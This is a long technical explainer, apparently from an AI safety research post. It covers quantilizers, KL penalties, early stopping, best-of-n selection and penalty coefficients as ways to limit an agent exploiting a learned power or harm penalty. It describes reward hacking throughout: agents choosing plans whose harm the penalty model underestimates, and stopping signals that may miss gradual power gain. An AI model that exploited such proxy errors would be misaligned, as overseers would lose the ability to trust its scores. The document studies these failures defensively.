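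A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this optimality theorem is the important part of Taylor's work, since RLHF already keeps agents close to a base policy. The theorem is most relevant when designers have a policy they trust but know little about what might go wrong. If they know more, for instance that the model makes mistakes only about plans involving money, they can do better by restricting only those plans.

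### From a limit on harm to a limit on losses

Designers care about R − λP, not just about harm. Applying the bound to the amount of underestimation, and counting overestimates as zero, gives

E_Q[R − λP] ≥ E_Q[R − λP̂] − (λ/q)·E_π₀[max(P − P̂, 0)]

In the example, the base policy's average underestimate is 0.1. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average proxy score is 4.1, and the possible loss is 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2, which leaves a guarantee of 2.1. The agent achieves exactly 2.1 because the only plan with an underestimated penalty is also the top-ranked one.

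In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves a version of the guarantee for designers who know only the average net error, in which overestimates can cancel underestimates. In the notation used here, if λ(P − P̂) averages at most k under the base policy and λ(P̂ − P) never exceeds c, the quantilizer's true score falls below its proxy score by at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.2, c = 2 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 20, compared with 2 if k limited the average underestimate alone. Designers therefore have good reason to measure underestimates separately when they test a penalty model.

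The base policy's average error should be small if the penalty model was trained on ordinary behavior, because that training data should include most of the harms that ordinary behavior causes. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post about the same results, offers the similar intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make.

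Carey also describes two cases where quantilization isn't the best choice. If the proxy's errors are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. If the proxy can overrate a plan by only a limited amount but underrate it without limit, either the maximizer or the imitator has the best guarantee. Penalties mostly avoid both cases. A true penalty is at least zero, so the model can't overestimate it by more than the estimate itself. A ceiling on the network's output therefore gives a value for c, though it also keeps the estimate from showing how bad the worst plans are.

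MIRI also mentions Taylor's point that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If a base policy's plans cause an average harm of 10 and an average benefit of 11, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause an expected harm of up to 100, with no guarantee that the benefit would also grow.

### How small q can safely be

If the base policy would cause a catastrophe with probability p, a q-quantilizer would cause it with probability at most p/q. This limit is useful only if q is far larger than p. Suppose the base policy would cause a catastrophe in one of every million plans. The quantilizer's probability of causing it is then at most 1 in 10,000 at q = 0.01, and at most 1 in 100 at q = 0.0001. At q = 0.000001, the quantilizer might cause the catastrophe every time.

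An agent usually makes many decisions, so even a limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 decisions may be too high. At 1,000 decisions a day, that limit would permit an average of one catastrophe every ten days, whereas the base policy would average one in nearly three years.

Choosing q also requires an estimate of p. A designer who checked the true consequences of about 3 million plans from the base policy, and found no catastrophe, could be 95 percent confident that p was below one in a million. Few designers could check that many plans, and any who did would have to be able to recognize a catastrophic one. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. They compare a good base policy to a heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a safe apple, even if they can't tell whether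 any particular apple is safe.

They also say that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, as q falls from 0.38 to 0.1 to 0.01, the average proxy score rises from 4.0 to 4.1 to 5, while the true score falls from 3.5 to 2.1 to −15. A designer who tuned q by the proxy score would keep lowering it as the true score got worse.

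The outcome depends most on how common good plans are compared with harmful plans that score well. Within the top fraction, a quantilizer keeps the base policy's relative odds between plans. A is 37 times as likely as C under the base policy, so once q is small enough to exclude D, the agent picks C at least 1 time in 38. If useful plans were as rare as C, no value of q would separate them from C.

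The same arithmetic applies when an agent hands control to another agent. An agent that only aims for a good enough score might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid this if doing so would be very unusual under the base policy. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also includes quantilizers among the decision rules it covers, so choosing actions at random does not remove the tendency to seek power.

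### Capping every ratio instead of an average

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average log of that ratio. The quantilizer's cap also keeps its KL divergence from the base policy to at most log(1/q) nats and its χ² divergence to at most 1/q − 1. However, a limit on KL divergence doesn't cap every ratio. A KL limit of about 0.08 nats lets a one-in-a-million event become a one-in-a-hundred event, but a quantilizer with q = 0.92, whose divergence is also at most about 0.08 nats, could raise the event's chance only to about 1.1 in a million.

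The two methods also respond differently to the penalty coefficient. With a KL penalty at β = 1, raising λ from 2 to 4 increases the chance of picking C from 7 percent to 31 percent, because C's lead over A grows. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, which stays C, A, D, B, so at q = 0.1 it picks C 10 percent of the time at either λ. Once an error has put a harmful plan first, overestimating that plan's score even more doesn't make the quantilizer more likely to pick it.

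A drawback of ignoring the size of the scores is that the agent treats a plan that barely makes the cutoff the same as a far better one. This doesn't matter in the four-plan example, where the quantilizer's best expected R − 2P is 3.5, compared with 2.76 for the best KL penalty. Under a KL penalty, D becomes rare only if the agent responds strongly to differences in score, which also raises the odds of C relative to A. A quantilizer can drop D without changing those odds. However, finding either optimum requires knowing the true penalties.

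The exact optimum of the KL objective also limits how much each plan's probability can increase, but an imperfectly trained policy may exceed that limit. A quantilizer that works by sampling automatically stays within its own limit.

### Plans with many steps

An agent that acts over many steps could quantilize its choice at each step or draw complete plans and quantilize those. Quantilizing each step is easier, but the caps multiply, so over T steps the probability of a whole sequence of actions can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. At q = 0.5, the maximum factor over ten steps is 1,024. At q = 0.9, where the agent rejects only the worst tenth of its options at each step, the maximum over 100 steps is about 38,000. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, the agent could reject only the worst 2.3 percent at each step.

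Taylor illustrates the difference between quantilizing choices separately and together with an agent that picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, where the base policy picks uniformly. If the agent quantilizes each number at q = 1/8, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. The base policy picks such a pair with probability 1/64, so any harm that occurs only with these pairs becomes 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/8 limits the increase to a factor of 8, but lowers the average score from about 1.88 to 1.67. At q = 1/64, quantilizing the pair gives the same limit as quantilizing each number separately at q = 1/8, and a slightly higher average score.

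The factor returns to 1/q if the steps don't affect one another and the total harm is a sum of harms that each depend on only one step's action. Taylor warns that this assumption can be very dangerous. In one example, an agent buys or sells a single share each minute, and the base policy does each half the time. Unknown to the designers, another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and later runs the record as a program. The agent could write a dangerous program without making any choice more than twice as likely as it is under the base policy. For a 1,000-bit program, the whole sequence would be about 10³⁰¹ times as likely as under the base policy.

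Quantilizing complete plans avoids this, but it requires drawing and scoring at least 1/q plans, each of which may run to thousands of steps. That is easy for q = 0.1 but hopeless for q = one in a billion, where the agent would have to search for good plans instead of sampling them. Ordinary search doesn't return plans in proportion to their base probabilities, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Designers might train a network to produce a quantilizer's choices directly, but a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter described training one as an open problem.

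Vanessa Kosoy worked out a compromise for MDPs with finitely many states, in which the cap applies to states instead of whole sequences. Kosoy assumes an unknown, non-negative penalty in each state whose average under the base policy is at most 1, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return. In the notation used for occupancy measures, the agent maximizes

J(π, f̂) − η·maxₛ μ_π(s)/μ_π₀(s)

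where μ(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and η sets how heavily the unknown penalty counts. The maximum appears because the worst possible penalty is concentrated on a single state, the one whose share of time the agent has increased most. If η is at least the base policy's average loss from underestimated penalties, the result is a lower bound on the true return. An agent whose small advantages added up until it reached states that the base policy almost never visits would pay an enormous price, even if no single action looked unusual.

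The best policy for this objective needs only the current state as input, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose randomly. It can be found by linear programming. There is generally no top fraction to sample from, because a policy can't visit states in arbitrary proportions. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that an exact solution takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so finding it is in principle no harder than ordinary optimization. But the method requires a known transition rule and a list of all the states. It handles the trading example only if the recorded file is part of the state, and a 1,000-bit file has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, which is too many to list.

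### Early experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states, such as a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower. The paper's agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This agent is a quantilizer over states with a uniform base distribution and a fixed score threshold instead of a fixed q.

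Everitt and colleagues prove that if a fraction c of states is corrupt, the best reward threshold is 1 − √c, and the agent's average reward is at most 1 − (1 − √c)² below that of an agent that knows the true rewards. For c = 0.1 percent, the loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, two agents that maximize expected reward can lose nearly all of it. The theorem assumes that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can stay wherever it likes. They acknowledge that this is rarely true outside toy problems.

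The outcome depends heavily on what the agent samples from. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that chooses randomly among the actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses randomly between the two states will end up there half the time. Sampling among high-scoring policies fails for the same reason if many of them are different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that samples among policies whose rewards come from different states, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use.

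They tested the simple version in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. Each agent did 100 runs of a million steps each. The table gives the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
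| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents did roughly as well as a random pick among the high-reward tiles, which would earn 0.6 and 0.72 on average. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that settled on the corrupt tile stayed there. With one goal tile, all three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the same two others, so the expected reward should have been 0.45 for each threshold. The much lower scores at δ = 0.5 and 0.8 suggest that the program departed from the definition in some way.

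Carey used harder tasks and human demonstrations. Each had a flawed, hand-specified reward:

- In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, the agent earned reward for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly. There were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must move forward, it earned reward for leaning forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, it earned the game's score, but the designers also wanted it not to trap the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

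Of the three, Video Pinball is the closest to the case of a power or impact penalty, because the true objective was the score minus a penalty that the agent's reward left out. It is also the only one where the theory gives a guarantee. Carey built each quantilizer by ranking whole episodes by the flawed reward and training a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey then compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed reward.

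The maximizer exploited its reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers always beat it on true performance. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitation, despite the guarantee in Video Pinball. One possible reason is a shortage of data. The top 1 percent of demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on so few episodes may approximate the quantilizer in the theorems poorly, and Carey notes that the guarantee applies only to the exact quantilizer.

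### Relatives in current models

Recent experiments on large models mostly test methods related to quantilization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models that generate several answers and use a learned reward to choose among them. It shows that for a broad class of such methods, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. As a remedy, it tests hedging, or placing less confidence in very high scores. Its HedgeTune algorithm finds how much to hedge. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune reduced exploitation of the learned reward and gave a better tradeoff between reward and distance from the original model.

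*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Its setup is closer to using a learned penalty, because the agent ranks candidate actions by a combination of predicted task success and predicted safety. As the number of candidates grew, the agent increasingly favored ones whose predicted scores were too high. One remedy it tests is soft selection among 75 candidates, which distributes the choice among several high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one.

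Soft selection has part of a quantilizer's guarantee. Any rule that picks one of 75 independent draws from the base policy can make an option at most 75 times as likely as it was under that policy, because the option must first appear among the draws. But the robot selects again at each decision, so the limit for a whole episode is multiplied by 75 each time. Neither paper's method is a quantilizer over complete plans, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* page still describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

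### Does a quantilizer add anything to a good generative model?

For a language model, the obvious base policy is the model itself, prompted to act as a good and capable person would. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that a quantilizer then adds little. With q near 1, the agent does what an ordinary good person might do, which is unlikely to be catastrophic but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. With a tiny q, it picks outputs to which the model assigns very low probability. These might be the work of a biologist more brilliant than any alive, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Prompting the model to act as a more capable person involves much the same tradeoff between power and safety, without a quantilizer.

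A reply in the comments said that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which are meant to be safer than agents that maximize, not to make generative models safer. They are meant for cases where the training distribution is safe and the designers don't have to filter very hard to get a good result. The same commenter thought that the statistical tradeoff was probably less important than the risk of an unsafe training distribution. That risk is serious because a quantilizer multiplies an imitator's mistakes along with everything else.

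Both sides seem right about different comparisons. In the worst case, a quantilizer is always at least as risky as plain sampling from the model, and it helps only if the proxy score is informative. Unlike prompting, though, it puts a known limit on how much more likely a dangerous output becomes. Choosing at random from the best tenth of the model's plans makes a dangerous one at most ten times as likely. Asking for a genius might make it twice as likely or a million times as likely, and nobody can tell which in advance.

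The commenter also suggested that designers could avoid repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs. One round with q = 0.1 would keep the factor near 10 if the second model copied the filtered outputs accurately. Each further round could multiply the factor by 10 again, so after three rounds a dangerous plan could be 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

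## When should training or search stop?

Developers can limit optimization strength during training and at decision time. Training moves a policy away from the base policy step by step, and developers can stop it early. At decision time, an agent can draw several candidate plans and keep the one with the best proxy score, and developers can limit how many it draws. If a system uses both training and selection, their effects compound. In the four-plan example, training with a KL penalty at β = 1 leaves a 7 percent chance of C, the harmful plan whose estimated penalty is zero. If the agent then draws ten plans from the trained policy and keeps the best, that chance rises to about 50 percent.

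### Training as a path through a polytope

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues work out when to stop training by treating policies as points in space. A policy's coordinates are its occupancy measure, a list of numbers with one for each state-action pair. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a policy that never chooses at random. In the four-plan example, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one plan at each corner.

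A policy's return is the dot product of its occupancy measure with the list of rewards, so each objective has a direction in which return rises fastest. Only the part of that direction within the polytope matters, because policies can't differ in any other direction. Karwowski and colleagues define θ as the angle between the true objective and the proxy after projecting both onto the polytope's directions. This angle is zero exactly when the two objectives rank all policies identically.

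Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and if θ is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face, it must turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true return. The path turns again at each further face, and after each turn the proxy rises less per unit of distance.

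A direction at angle φ to the proxy can lower some true objective within θ of the proxy only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. The stopping rule follows from this. Training should stop at the first step for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁, f̂) − J(πᵢ, f̂)] / ‖μᵢ₊₁ − μᵢ‖ < sin(θ)·‖Mf̂‖

where f̂ is the proxy, μᵢ is the occupancy measure at step i, and M is the projection. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the other way round.) The right side without sin θ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can ever rise. At θ = 10 degrees, training may continue until the proxy's rate of gain falls to 17 percent of that maximum. At 30 degrees it must stop at 50 percent, and at 60 degrees at 87 percent.

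If the rate of gain only falls, as it does on the steepest path, this stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any point on the path. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a regularized objective that achieves the best worst-case true return among all policies, including those off the training path.

### What the stopping rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in gridworlds and other small environments. They drew random pairs of rewards, took one of each pair as the true reward and used mixtures of the two as proxies. The reward errors were therefore artificial, and the tests did not cover learned rewards or power penalties. Across 30,400 data points, true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases as optimization strength increased. With the stopping rule and the correct θ, true return never fell, though numerical problems left 320 cases without a result.

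The average loss of true reward from stopping early was large compared with full optimization, ranging from 10 percent in randomly generated MDPs to 44 percent in a gridworld with a cliff. In the random MDPs, the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss. Among the cases where full optimization caused a drop in true reward, the paper's trend line implies that stopping early gave a higher true return on average only if the drop it avoided was more than about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible true returns.

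Developers can avoid some of this loss by collecting more data when training reaches the stopping point. They could measure the true objective there, improve the proxy, lower θ and resume training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if repeated improvements bring θ to zero, this procedure ends at the policy that is best for the true objective.

### The angle for a penalized objective

For power penalties, the two objectives are R − λP and R − λP̂. At λ = 0 they are identical, so θ is zero. As λ grows, the reward matters less, and θ approaches the angle between the true and estimated penalties. In between, θ need not rise steadily, as the four-plan example shows.

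| λ | θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 52° |
| 1 | 90° |
| 2 | 79° |
| 4 | 67° |
| Very large | 57° |

At λ = 1, B's reward of 10 and its correctly estimated penalty of 10 cancel out. That leaves A, on which the two objectives agree, and C, on which they disagree just as strongly. The same can happen whenever reward comes mostly from gaining power, because the penalty then cancels most of the reward and errors make up much of what remains. Changing λ during training would also change θ, so the stopping threshold would have to change too.

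Overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues warn that underestimating it can be as bad as having no stopping rule. At λ = 2, the steepest path from the base policy first eliminates B, which raises expected R − 2P from 1.13 to 1.20. It then moves probability from D (doing nothing) to A and C, and C gains twice as fast as A because its proxy score is higher. With the correct θ of 79 degrees, the rule stops training as soon as B is gone. An estimate of 10 degrees lets training continue until C has a probability of 42 percent and expected R − 2P is −4.0. With any estimate below about 3 degrees, training ends with C chosen every time, and developers whose tests missed C would estimate θ as zero.

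### Why the training method matters

The steepest path is a poor model of some kinds of training because its measure of distance ignores how likely each plan was at the start. A plan with a base probability of 1 percent can therefore gain probability as quickly as one with 37 percent. Policy gradient instead changes each output's probability in proportion to how likely it already is. This is why, in Shang and colleagues' result, errors on sufficiently rare outputs have little effect for a limited training time.

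The four-plan example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent has a separate adjustable preference for each plan and training follows the exact policy gradient at λ = 2. By the time A's probability reaches 90 percent, C's has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, and expected R − 2P is about 3.4, above the 2.76 that the best KL penalty achieves. Training still converges on C eventually, but this takes thousands of times longer, so almost any stopping time in a very wide range works.

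Karwowski and colleagues' rule would forbid this training from the first step. Moving probability from D to A raises the proxy at only about a quarter of the maximum rate, and some possible true objective 79 degrees from the proxy would fall. The rule guards against a fall in any such objective, including many that are nothing like the real one. However, the favorable result depends on having a separate preference for each plan. A neural network shares parameters between plans, so training on common plans could also raise the probability of a rare harmful one.

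### Overoptimization curves

The rule is also hard to apply to large systems, because it requires occupancy measures and a projection that nobody can compute exactly at that scale. For language models, researchers have mostly measured how true reward changes during optimization. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized GPT-3-series language models against the smaller ones.

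Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gain in true reward closely followed

d(α − β·d) for picking the best of n answers

d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β here has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. By the best-of-n formula, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is about 7.4, so developers who stop somewhat late lose less. The best-of-n formula, fitted to results for n up to 1,000, also correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

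Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so true reward fell more slowly. But making the language model larger barely changed the divergence at which true reward peaked. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a stopping point in nats that is safe for one method may be unsafe for the other.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also compared KL penalties with early stopping. In their setup, a model at a given distance from its starting point had the same true reward whatever the KL coefficient. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping there. The penalty also widened the gap between learned and true reward. They cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

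Later work extended these curves but didn't settle how KL penalties compare with early stopping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve, so they need a stopping point too. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty gave a better model at the end of training, but early stopping might have done the same. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that KL penalties on each token restrict training too much, and they propose a measure of unusual answers that developers can use to decide when to stop.

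Even where a KL penalty and early stopping reach the same policy, only early stopping requires someone to judge when to stop. Training with a KL penalty settles at that policy, whereas after early stopping, any further training on the same objective starts changing the policy again.

### Examining fewer plans

Best-of-n sampling draws n plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, it makes no plan more than n times as likely as it was before selection. The table shows the four-plan example at λ = 2.

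| n | Chance of A | Chance of C | Expected estimated penalty | Expected true penalty | Expected R − 2P | KL (nats) | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 86% | 5% | 0.86 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.37 | 6.71 | −8.05 | 2.63 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 | 10.0 | −15.0 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

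The agent picks C whenever C appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The best choice is n = 5, which does almost as well as the best KL penalty and requires no training.

The last column is the bound ln n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose u is the fraction of the base policy's plans that have a lower proxy score than a given plan. If no two draws are ever the same, best-of-n multiplies the probability of that plan by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log of this factor is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the chosen plan, which gives the formula.

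*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers treated it as exact. The formula is accurate when repeats are rare, as with long texts, but the gap grows without limit once n is large enough that the top plan appears in nearly every batch. In the example, the true divergence can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, because C has a base probability of 1 percent. A developer who used the formula would overstate the divergence, which is safer than understating it.

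### How to choose n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good target policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under the base policy, and C, the coverage, is the average of the target policy's probabilities divided by the base policy's. C/n shrinks as n grows because the agent is more likely to draw a good answer. The other term grows because the agent is also more likely to draw a badly overrated one.

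The growing term arises because no plan becomes more than n times as likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among chosen plans is therefore at most ε√n. In the four-plan example, λ(P − P̂) is 20 for C and zero otherwise, so ε is 2. At n = 100 the limit is 20, and the actual average error is 12.7.

Balancing the terms gives a best n proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Cutting the model's error to an eighth therefore raises the best n only fourfold. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n gives best-of-n the best possible guarantee in general. They propose a method that achieves it by sampling from the policy that maximizes learned reward minus a χ² penalty. This guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, so developers can draw as many samples as their compute allows, but they still have to choose the penalty's strength.

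In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion by judging answers on win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers them to the base model's. By this standard, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, though it still exploits errors when n is too large. They also propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Win rate suits chatbots, but it is a poor standard for power because it counts how often the agent loses and ignores by how much. For example, it would be the same if C's true penalty were 10,000 instead of 10.

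Another approach is to measure the best n for best-of-n sampling directly. HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, needs a one-time sample of answers with both learned and true scores. It estimates how true reward varies with the learned score's percentile u, and solves for the n at which the expected value of r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ is zero, where r is the true reward and u is uniform between 0 and 1. At that n, one more sample makes no difference to the expected true reward. In an artificial test where the learned reward was wrong about only the top 5 percent of answers, a related method with a tuned amount of randomness scored about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward.

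HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, but the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose the example had a fifth plan that was harmless, very rare and better than all the others on both objectives. As n grew, the agent would move from D to A, then to C, and finally to the fifth plan, so the true score would rise, fall and rise again. The theorem holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the learned score increases.

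The sample of true scores also has to be much larger than any n under consideration. If the sample happened to miss C, HedgeTune would set no limit on n.

Developers can also make the choice of n matter less. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so they lower the answer's score. On a set of school math problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent accuracy and fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. With the correction, it peaked at 82.6 percent and fell only to 81.1.

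When a learned score is bad enough, even a small amount of selection on it makes results worse. On harder reasoning tasks that the network had not trained on, ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent, and the corrected version fell from 18.5 to 11.0. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, at 22.1 percent for n = 512.

### What to watch for

All these methods depend on a measure that the agent doesn't optimize. The estimated penalty can't be that measure, because it falls as exploitation increases, both with best-of-n and with a weak KL penalty.

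*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping signals in a simulated computing cluster that ran many training jobs, some of which exploited their learned reward. Stopping after two consecutive falls in a held-out score caught 99 percent of the exploiting jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught only 38 percent and wrongly stopped 25 percent. The two-falls rule saved 24 percent of the planned computation when checks came at every 5 percent of training, but less than 1 percent when they came at every 30 percent.

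These results are probably optimistic, because the simulator made held-out scores peak partway through each exploiting run and then decline steadily. An agent that gains dangerous power once in 10,000 plans might not visibly lower any average. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such plan, auditors would have to check the true consequences of about 30,000 plans. Checking 59 would be enough for a plan with a 5 percent chance, like C at n = 5.

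A stopping signal for power also has to work before the harm occurs. When the score falls, EvalStop restores the best earlier version of the model, which repairs a chatbot completely. But restoring an earlier version does not undo an agent's actions during training, such as copying itself or acquiring money. Auditors would therefore have to examine the agent's plans before it carries them out, or confine training to a simulation.

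Miao and colleagues use a signal that requires no true scores. They compare the agent's answers with the starting model's inside a specially trained reward model and measure what share of the agent's answers are statistical outliers. This could give earlier warning than a fall in quality, but it detects unusual behavior rather than harm, so it might miss an agent that gained power through many ordinary-looking steps.

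### Held-out measures wear out

Each time developers use a held-out measure to choose a stopping point, they select partly for the measure's errors. If they compare the average scores of ten equally good versions of an agent, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Similarly, the lowest of ten estimated penalties will be too low. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that the problem is worse when each new test depends on earlier results, and gives an algorithm for reusing held-out data more safely. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that algorithm reveals only a noisy result when the held-out data disagree with the rest of the data. The number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows with the square of the amount of held-out data.

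These guarantees apply to chance errors in a sample. Fresh human audits of each version have such errors, and more audits reduce them. A second penalty model used as the held-out measure has fixed errors, which more testing does not reduce. If it was trained on the same data as the first model, it may also set the penalty too low for the same plans.

Still, choosing among saved versions is much weaker selection than training. Picking one of 20 versions makes any outcome at most 20 times as likely as picking one at random. The danger grows when developers change the training settings and retry after each disappointing result, since 50 runs with 20 versions each raise that factor to 1,000. One precaution is to keep a separate set of audits out of these decisions and use it once, before deployment. If the agent fails and developers retrain it until it passes, they are using that set as another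 stopping signal.

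## How large should the penalty coefficient be allowed to grow?

A higher penalty coefficient λ discourages the harm that the penalty model detects, but it also gives the agent more reason to pick plans whose penalties the model underestimates. A cap on λ reduces what the agent gains by finding such a plan but, unlike the other three methods, does not limit how widely the agent searches.

### A window between two thresholds

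In the four-plan example, an agent that maximizes R − λP̂ scores A at 6 − λ, B at 10 − 10λ, C at 5 and D at 0.

| λ | Plan chosen | Reward | Estimated penalty | True penalty | R − 2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | B | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.44 to 1 | A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Above 1 | C | 5 | 0 | 10 | −15 |

Reward and estimated penalty both fall each time the agent switches plans. A designer who saw only those two columns would think the agent was becoming steadily more cautious. With a KL penalty, the agent switches gradually, depending on the ratio λ/β, but in the same order.

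The designers in this example would give up two units of reward to avoid one unit of penalty, so the best coefficient for an imperfect estimate can be lower than the coefficient of 2 that matches their preferences.

The lower threshold is 4/9, the reward B offers over A divided by B's extra estimated penalty. The upper threshold is 1/1, the reward the agent gives up by moving from A to C divided by the estimated penalty it avoids. The upper threshold need not be higher than the lower one. If C earned 5.7 instead of 5, it would overtake A at λ = 0.3, and the agent would switch from B to C at 0.43 without ever choosing A.

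Capping λ guarantees that a harmful plan must earn a minimum reward to beat A. Because an estimated penalty can't be negative, that minimum is 6 − λ, which is 5.5 at λ = 0.5 but only 1 at λ = 5. A lower cap therefore excludes more harmful plans with low rewards, but it doesn't limit how harmful the remaining ones are.

Raising λ backfires only when the model rates a harmful plan as safer than the useful one. Suppose C didn't exist, but another plan earned 8 and had a true penalty of 10 that the model estimated as 2. That plan would beat A only while λ was below 2. A designer would therefore need to raise λ for A to beat this plan, but lower it for A to beat C. If both plans were available, no value of λ would lead the agent to choose A.

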